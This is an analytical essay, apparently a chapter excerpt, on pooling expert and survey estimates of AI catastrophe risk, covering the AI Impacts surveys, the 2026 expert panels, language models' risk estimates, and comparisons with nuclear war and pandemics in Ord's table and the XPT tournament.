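Track records may still be useful, since most of the questions had horizons of about three years and the next set will resolve in 2030. But for now, there is no reason to expect that weighting the tournament's participants by their scores would produce a very different estimate of AI risk.

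### The "Dissolving AI Risk" dispute

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that if somebody builds an artificial general intelligence, the best estimate of the chance that it gets out of control and causes a catastrophe is about 1.6%. The Fund's own central figure was 15%.

The essay started from a survey of 42 people, mostly readers of websites where AI risk is a regular topic. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Using a framework adapted from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, they gave a probability for each of six steps leading to catastrophe, and they also estimated the overall probability directly. The author changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% to convert them to odds. He admitted that this made someone who wrote 99.9% count as more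 certain than someone who wrote 100%.

He then made up 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one he drew an answer to every step at random from the survey and multiplied the six. A single low answer is enough to make the product low, so more than half of the results were below 3%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of their odds. In the comments, he and his critics worked out several alternatives from the same survey:

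| What was averaged, and how | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct answers, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Each step, geometric mean of odds, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each step, arithmetic mean, then multiplied | 9.7% |
| 5,000 synthetic forecasts, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Each person's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| 5,000 synthetic forecasts, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The main objection was that the essay treated the synthetic forecasts as worlds we might live in, and the risks in possible worlds should be combined with the arithmetic mean. Suppose a fair coin decides whether we live in a world with a 1% risk of catastrophe or one with a 49% risk. The overall risk is 25%. Someone offered a bet that wins $80 if the catastrophe happens and loses $20 if it doesn't should accept it, because she gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and if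 she used that figure, she would wrongly refuse the bet.

Another commenter noted that the essay gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35 to the overall risk, and that product, about 2.7%, is more than 1.6%.

Others objected to the inputs. A careless respondent's very low answer could appear in many synthetic forecasts, and the pooled figure rose to about 7% when the author tried trimming extreme answers. People also tend to give middling probabilities to each step of a long chain, and the product of six such probabilities is small. Critics added that requiring every step to happen leaves out other routes to catastrophe, so the model tends to produce low numbers whichever pooling rule is used.

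The author replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, though he accepted there was a case for the simple mean. He cared more about the spread of the forecasts than about the combined figure. If a builder tells you that your house has either a 1% or a 50% yearly chance of catching fire, depending on who did the wiring, the average is a poor guide to what to do, and it would be better to find out who did the wiring.

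That seems right about the value of investigating, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. If the 5,000 results are possible worlds, the law of total probability gives 9.65%. If they are forecasts, nobody made them, since each one combines answers from several people. The geometric mean of the respondents' own products, 2.3%, is easier to defend as a pooled forecast, but nearly all the respondents put the overall risk above 1.6% when asked directly. So the low headline figure depended on both the averaging rule and the choice to ask about six steps instead of asking for one overall answer.

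### Does pooling make forecasts more accurate?

Pooling usually makes ordinary forecasts more accurate. *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of an already large literature, concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complicated ones. More recently, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, listed new pooling algorithms among five reasons for their forecasting team's success.

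Sevilla compared the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. He used the Brier score, the average squared error, on which lower is better. Without extra weight for recent forecasts, the arithmetic mean scored 0.138, the median 0.134 and the mean of log odds 0.130. Extremizing the mean of log odds lowered its score to 0.126. Always answering 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.230.

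The ranking of the rules agrees with the theory, but the gaps are small. The extremizing factor also fitted these questions well in hindsight, which makes extremizing look better than it should. The factor from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory did as well on this score without any fitting, although Neyman cautioned that aggregators should ultimately take the factor from data.

The 2022 tournament is closer to the subject of AI catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a rule that predicted no change, and they did not beat one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

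The participants made similar mistakes about AI. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Most participants were wrong in the same direction, so no average of their answers would have been close to what happened.

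Shared error is the main reason to doubt that the gains from pooling carry over to AI catastrophe. Suppose each expert's error in log odds has a shared part, from reading the same papers and arguments, and a personal part, and that both are typically about 1. A single expert's typical error is then the square root of 2, or about 1.4. Averaging five experts' log odds reduces it to 1.1. With a thousand experts it is still 1, enough to make the pooled odds almost three times too high or too low. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* treats such overlap formally, and in its model the pooled result is quite sensitive to it.

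For Metaculus questions, an aggregator can estimate the shared error from how earlier pools turned out and correct for it. She can't do that for a catastrophe that happens once or never. Short-run scores also can't easily show whether 0.1% or 1% was the better forecast of a rare event. If the event doesn't occur, the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001, and telling the forecasters apart reliably would take hundreds of comparable events. The minister therefore has to choose a pooling rule for AI catastrophe based mainly on what she thinks the experts know and how much of that knowledge they share.

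## Surveys that pool estimates of AI catastrophe

The best-known pooled estimates of AI catastrophe come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its most quoted result is the median probability that AI researchers give to human extinction or something comparable, which was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2026, other researchers put similar questions to AI safety leaders, a panel of forecasters, the audience of a public talk and 241 language models. The medians in these surveys range from 2% to more than 60%, largely because the surveys asked different groups about different things.

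### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach who had published in any of six leading venues for AI research. It contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers. It then removed the answers of people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The dates for 2023 in the comparison below come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND.

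| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | 2116 | 2098 |

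The extinction question has three versions, and the table gives the results for the most general one. Portfolio also reports the 2024 answers to all three together, from 1,489 people. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, so the upper quartile is about 25%. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers.

The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only two points. Round numbers probably explain most of the difference. People tend to answer 5% or 10% rather than 7%, so the median stays at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, and then it jumps. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 put the probability at 10% or more, depending on the version they answered. A shift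 of less than ten points in the share of researchers answering 10% or more was therefore probably enough to double the median, so the doubling doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried.

Some of that shift may also come from a change in who answered, since the response rate fell by a third. Portfolio adds that the researchers think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts uses.

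### Three versions of one question

AI Impacts randomly assigns the three versions of its question. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second adds "within the next 100 years", and the third specifies human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third.

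The time limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, the figure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites. Such a small change is reasonable if researchers think that most of the danger comes from machines that outperform people, and expect those machines well within a century.

The result for the third version is odd because extinction from losing control of AI systems can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. If every respondent were consistent, the median for the narrower question could be higher only by chance. The jump from 5% to 10% exaggerates what may be a small difference, but psychologists have often found that naming a specific cause makes an outcome seem more likely, and that may have happened here.

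Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, draws a weaker conclusion that avoids this problem. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that if the typical researcher assigns at least a 5% chance to extinction from AI within a century, or to extinction through loss of control, then they should assign at least 5% to extinction from AI in general. This is a legitimate way to pool answers to different questions because the general outcome includes the narrower ones, but it yields only a lower bound.

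The wording about disempowerment is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a probability of extinction, because a researcher's 20% may consist almost entirely of futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the median refers to literal extinction, and she sees some evidence that the fraction is low. She defends the broad wording by saying that AI Impacts wanted to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity's story even if some people survived. Newspapers often report the result as a "risk of extinction", which the answers don't support.

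Respondents also have to guess what governments will do. Suppose two researchers agree that unrestricted development would carry a 30% risk. One expects strict regulation after the first serious accident and answers 5%, while the other expects no regulation and answers 30%. A minister might use the median of their answers to decide whether to regulate, but that median partly depends on what the researchers expect ministers to do. Sarma and colleagues make a related point about forecasts of advanced AI. They argue that a decision-maker can learn little from the probability of an event alone about whether a particular policy would change it, and they recommend asking for forecasts under different policies.

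The two dates for automation show how much wording can change an answer. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled date was 2042. It asked others when every occupation could be automated, and the pooled date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so someone who expects the first milestone in 2042 should expect the second at about the same time. The answers are 56 years apart, and in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues think the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But as Portfolio describes the question, AI Impacts asked when occupations could be automated, which is a matter of capability. Portfolio reports that the researchers find it unclear why the gap is so large.

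AI Impacts asks some people for the probability that a milestone arrives by a given year, and others for the year by which the probability reaches a given level. Sarma and colleagues say that such changes of framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The pooled dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment.

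The extinction medians have been steadier. In the first three rounds, every version of the question had a median of 5% or 10%, as did a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes", with human extinction as the example. This suggests that exact wording affects these estimates less than it affects estimates of dates.

The answer format could still affect people's estimates. Grace describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, published in 2023, in which participants first read examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who saw the ordinary question.

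Some people have concluded that survey respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny. Grace replies that a person who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which can't be imprecise ways of writing one in a million. And researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. Their figures should be lower if thinking more about the subject exposed the mistake.

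These are good replies to the claim that 5% is a slip, but they don't fully answer the worry that many people have no settled probability and construct one from cues in the question. Examples about lightning may lower answers as artificially as a percentage box raises them. Grace says the figures are rough estimates, useful mainly for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

A survey that doesn't ask for percentages supports even less, though. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll in which the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could become a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% called this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. These answers show that concern is common, but not whether the typical respondent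 had 2% or 40% in mind.

### Who answers

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2024 did not respond, and critics suspect that those who did were unusually worried about AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, notes that researchers with strong views may be more likely to fill in a survey.

A modest bias of this kind would change the result. If researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the others, the 51% of respondents who gave such answers would correspond to only about 34% of the researchers invited, and the true median would be below 10%.

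The first round had a response rate of 21%. Its researchers compared 406 respondents with 399 authors who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), however, reports that respondents to a separate 2019 survey of authors from two large conferences were less widely cited than those who didn't reply, and more likely to work at universities. Neither comparison measures the opinions of the people who didn't reply.

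Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is small. Most people don't know what the survey is about when they agree to take it. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also pays respondents, usually $50, so that people without strong feelings take part. In 2022 it tried invitations with different logos, including that of an organisation known for its alarm about AI, and response rates barely changed, although Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

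She also points out that very few people quit. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. If everyone who quit or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried, the medians would still be 5%. This rebuts the common complaint that sceptics gave up halfway, but is weaker evidence against the possibility that they never opened the email.

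Her best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. Someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it. Only 10.3% of respondents reported a great deal of thought, so AI safety specialists must be a small part of the sample.

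That makes it hard to believe that activists produced the 5% median. The survey could still be biased in a subtler way, because people who think all long-range speculation about AI is a waste of time may avoid the survey, and they would probably give low numbers if made to answer. Grace mentions a poll of people who had declined the 2024 survey. Two of the 12 who replied said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this is.

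The argument also has a drawback. If people who have barely thought about the question give the same median as everyone else, the survey may be representative, but the typical answer does not reflect much expertise on catastrophe, since researchers don't learn how likely machines are to take control of a civilisation by publishing a paper on image recognition.

Some known biases run the other way. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher. Women were about 66% as likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. Both differences in response rate are smaller than the factor of two in the example above.

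Response rates as low as 10% are not unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. She also cites another large survey of AI researchers that got 4%. A low response rate can still be a problem even when it is common. Most of her checks concern the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate and a median estimate of 5%. They give good reason to believe that AI researchers typically put the risk at several percent, but less reason to believe that the typical figure is now exactly 10%.

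### Other panels, other medians

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, polled attendees before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of an audience at Harvard in March. From 19 May to 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with proven records on short-range questions) and members of the public.

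| Who answered | Outcome | Assumption | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 attendees of the safety summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | None | 25% |
| 89 members of the Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
| The same 89 people, after the talk | The same | The same | 60–80% |
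| AI experts on the institute's panel | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| The same experts | The same | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |

The summit's estimates were high, with a mean of 34%. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody answered below 5%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely become leaders in reducing it, so the summit's sample favours people who are worried about it, whereas the AI Impacts invitations do not. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, circulated memos by prominent members of the same community, and then asked for everyone's opinion. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

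The question also did not mention AI. One respondent attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Others disagreed about disempowerment. Some didn't count a future in which machines hold power but human preferences still shape the world, while one saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment but thought it might not be bad. The 25% median therefore combines answers based on somewhat different interpretations of the question.

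Kestin and Soares took their question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The median answer in that survey was 5%, and their audience's median before the event was about ten times as high. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The researchers acknowledge that people who chose to attend an evening event about the book are not a representative sample.

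They had also changed the question, asking people to assume that companies would proceed largely without outside interference. People no longer had to guess what governments would do, which should raise the answers. Seven ranges replaced the blank box, each with a label such as "possible but unlikely" for 20–40%. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone at 4% and someone at one in a million would have ticked the same box. Because the audience, the assumption and the format all differed, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from each.

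The event also raised the median estimate by a whole range. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. An hour of discussion can therefore change a pooled estimate substantially, at least among newcomers who have just heard one advocate make his case.

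The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the most precise definitions. It defines a major harm event as one in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, and a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

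These definitions explain a large apparent contradiction with another study from June 2026. Researchers at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, and the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel thought that 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the researchers counted as a catastrophe any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion would be a catastrophe in the MIT study but a major harm event in the Forecasting Research Institute's, where a catastrophe requires roughly 800 million deaths.

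The conditional figures are useful because they separate people's views on the pace of AI from their views on its danger. But a reader who wants one overall estimate must weight the scenarios by their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier published a figure of 23% for the rapid scenario. This was the panelists' prediction of what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled that scenario. It looked like the scenario's probability, but a panelist could be sure that the scenario would not happen and still expect 23% of her colleagues to think it had. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute reworded its report after readers objected.

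The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median was 15%, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk separately for each expert. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

### The agreement of language models

In November 2026, Kauk (2026) sent the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, as he reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He ran each query five times at every available reasoning setting and collected a 90% interval and a short explanation. The study cost about $35.

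The models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of estimates from the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 fell between 0% and 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

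Kauk argues that the models' 241 estimates, all close to the researchers' 2024 median, are not independent judgments. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text that probably include published surveys on this question, and then adjust the models' behaviour in similar ways. In 18% of cases, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The estimates may therefore be partly a summary of what people have written.

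A standard formula shows how little such opinions add. If the errors of any two among n forecasts have correlation r, the average of all of them is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 1.1. Nobody knows the real correlation, because that would require knowing the errors, and the narrow spread doesn't settle it. The estimates would also be close together if all the models were right, or if they had all absorbed the same mistake.

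Two patterns don't fit the idea that the models simply echo their training data. First, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: about 7% for a model costing $0.03 per million units of input text and about 13% for one costing $16. Kauk says more capable models may have better information about what AI systems can do, but that his data don't establish this. Second, longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate but widened the interval, mainly upwards. Newer models agreed more closely with one another than older ones did, which he thinks may only mean that they share more training data.

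He suggests a better test, in which developers keep published estimates out of the training data and see whether the models still settle near 10%. Until someone does, the result mainly describes what people hear when they ask a chatbot, which is usually a figure near 10% with little indication that researchers' own answers range from 0% to 100%.

### What the median hides

The 2024 researchers and the language models have the same median estimate, 10%, but the researchers' estimates vary much more. Almost all the models gave estimates close to 10%, while 49% of the researchers answered below 10% and 26% answered 25% or more.

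The researchers' mean of 18.2% gives an idea of how high some of those answers are. Suppose those below 10% averaged 3% and those between 10% and 25% averaged 15%. Together they would contribute only about 5 of the 18.2 points, so the most worried quarter would have to average about 50% to contribute the other 13. The 3% and 15% are guesses, but other plausible values also leave the most worried quarter contributing most of the total. A minister who sees only the median would not learn that roughly a quarter of the researchers may put the chance of disaster at about 50% on average.

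Public figures differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Expressed as odds, the first is at least about ten million times the second. Neither man would accept any average of the two as a reasonable compromise.

A wide spread can also mean either that each expert is unsure or that each is fairly confident of something the others reject. Most of the surveys collect only one probability per person, so they can't distinguish these cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can, because its members give ranges for many of their forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all their questions, each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the total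 variation. Their questions were mostly about AI progress, so the proportions could differ for catastrophe.

The median also does not show whether respondents disagree about AI or interpret the question differently. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, at the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both dates and risks. AI Impacts collects written comments from some respondents, and a number of these describe futures in which humanity survives, which shows that definitions do explain part of the disagreement.

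## Tables that rank AI against other catastrophic risks

Surveys that ask only about AI can't show whether it is more dangerous than nuclear war. That comparison requires estimates that treat several hazards in the same way. Three projects offer them: a poll at a conference in 2008, the table in Ord's *The Precipice*, and a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI ranks first or joint first in all three as a cause of extinction or permanent ruin, but the rankings differ a lot below first place. In the poll and the tournament, nuclear war overtakes AI when the question is about enormous numbers of deaths rather than extinction.

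### A poll of conference guests in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report an informal poll of people at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. These are the medians for six of the eight hazards:

| | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
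|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Of these six risks, the guests rated AI the least likely to kill a million people but tied with nanotech weapons as the most likely to kill everyone. They rated nuclear war twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people but a fifth as likely to cause extinction. They apparently thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone else too.

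Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the poll's results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. If the poll had 13 participants, as one account says, replacing two or three of them could have changed the ranking. The poll is now mainly of historical interest. Nanotech weapons, which tied with AI, have no row of their own in either of the later tables.

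### Ord's table

Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe in about the hundred years after 2020. The last column shows the range given by his margin of error, a factor of three either way.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | A third of it to three times it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 | 3.3% to 30% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1.1% to 10% |
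| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 1.1% to 10% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.7% to 6% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003% to 0.0003% |
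| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000003% to 0.0000003% |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | |

"Other human-made risks" include nanotechnology, permanent dystopias and dangerous scientific experiments. The rows add up to about 19%, and AI accounts for slightly more than half of that. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed Ord about how he reached these figures. He used quite different methods for different rows.

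Ord bases his estimate for natural hazards on humanity's record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, it would have been about 37%, so our survival would not be surprising. Ord therefore thinks the total natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century, and he settles on roughly 1 in 10,000. The longer record of our genus supports the lower figure.

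This argument covers hazards nobody has discovered yet, but it assumes that natural risk has not been rising. It is also stronger evidence about extinction than about a collapse of civilisation, since civilisation did not exist for most of the 2,000 centuries. Natural pandemics are a harder case, because people now travel more but also have antibiotics and understand germs. Ord thinks these changes leave the risk at about the same level.

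Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher than his figure for natural ones because somebody may intend an engineered disease to kill. Natural selection favours diseases that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help with that, but a military laboratory or a cult might set out to kill everyone. Ord attributes little of the risk to accidents with diseases that researchers have made more infectious, since these are still fairly similar to the wild versions.

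Toby Ord's estimate for AI multiplies two judgments. He puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%, which gives 10%. Someone who accepted his 50% but thought the chance of losing control was 2% would get 1%, which is lower than his figure for engineered pandemics. No record of past centuries can settle whether 20% or 2% is closer, so the estimates for the lowest-ranked risks have much better evidence behind them than the estimate for AI.

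Given his own margin of error, Ord can say that AI is riskier than nuclear war, but not that it is clearly riskier than engineered pandemics. His ranges for AI and engineered pandemics overlap between 3.3% and 10%, and the two risks would switch places if his AI estimate were 1.8 times too high and his pandemic estimate 1.8 times too low. His ranges for AI and nuclear war do not overlap, since the lowest figure for AI is about 11 times the highest for nuclear war. Even if each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, these two ranges would touch only at 1%.

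He also asks readers not to take the numbers as completely objective, and says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. His estimates assume that humanity will come to take these risks seriously and act on them. Without that response, he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high.

Each row also covers only the harm that a hazard does directly. Ord thinks that wars between great powers add more than a percentage point to existential risk over the century, which is over ten times his figure for nuclear war. Most of the added risk must therefore be counted in other rows, for instance because countries at war might rush to build dangerous weapons. He also guesses that existential risk over the century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower without climate change, although he gives climate change only 0.1% in its own row. A table of how much total risk would fall if each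 hazard disappeared would look less lopsided than the one he published.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table gives one person's views. To find out what a larger group thought, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, with 169 participants from June to October 2022. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in AI, nuclear war, biological risk or existential risk in general.

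Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explained earlier that year why an ordinary forecasting tournament suits this subject badly. Forecasters must wait a long time to learn how accurate they were, short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast individually and wrote down their reasons, and later worked in teams that tried to persuade one another. Each team wrote a shared document with the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and the main disagreements. Participants could earn money for accuracy on questions up to 2030 and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

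For later years, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more if they predicted well. Some evidence links this skill with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. The method also rewards people who share the crowd's mistakes, since they will predict the crowd well. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The lower figure could be more accurate, but superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

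The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. The table gives the median probability of each by 2100.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts on the hazard | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts on the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
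| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause (all experts) | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards apart from disease ranked last as causes of catastrophe. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.05%, and the experts' was 0.09% according to Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog. Superforecasters gave these hazards a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction, more than they gave natural pathogens.

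The two rows for pathogens come from a different procedure. Participants answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without explaining or debating their reasons, because the organisers' funders worried that a written debate about how a disease might kill everyone could help someone who wanted to make such a disease.

Participants' methods depended on whether a risk had a historical record to start from. On natural pandemics, teams usually began with the past frequency of diseases that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. They most often put this at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most participants then lowered the figure because medicine has improved, and the superforecasters' median was 3.63%. For most questions about biological weapons, the past frequency was zero. On AI, the teams debated whether sufficiently advanced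 systems would exist in time and how they could kill so many people. Sceptics argued that a machine would have little reason to make the effort to kill the millions of people who live in remote places.

### Why AI and nuclear war change places

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts gives about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. These are only rough estimates of the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, but the gap is so large that the superforecasters must have thought this chance was much higher for AI, which makes their two views consistent.

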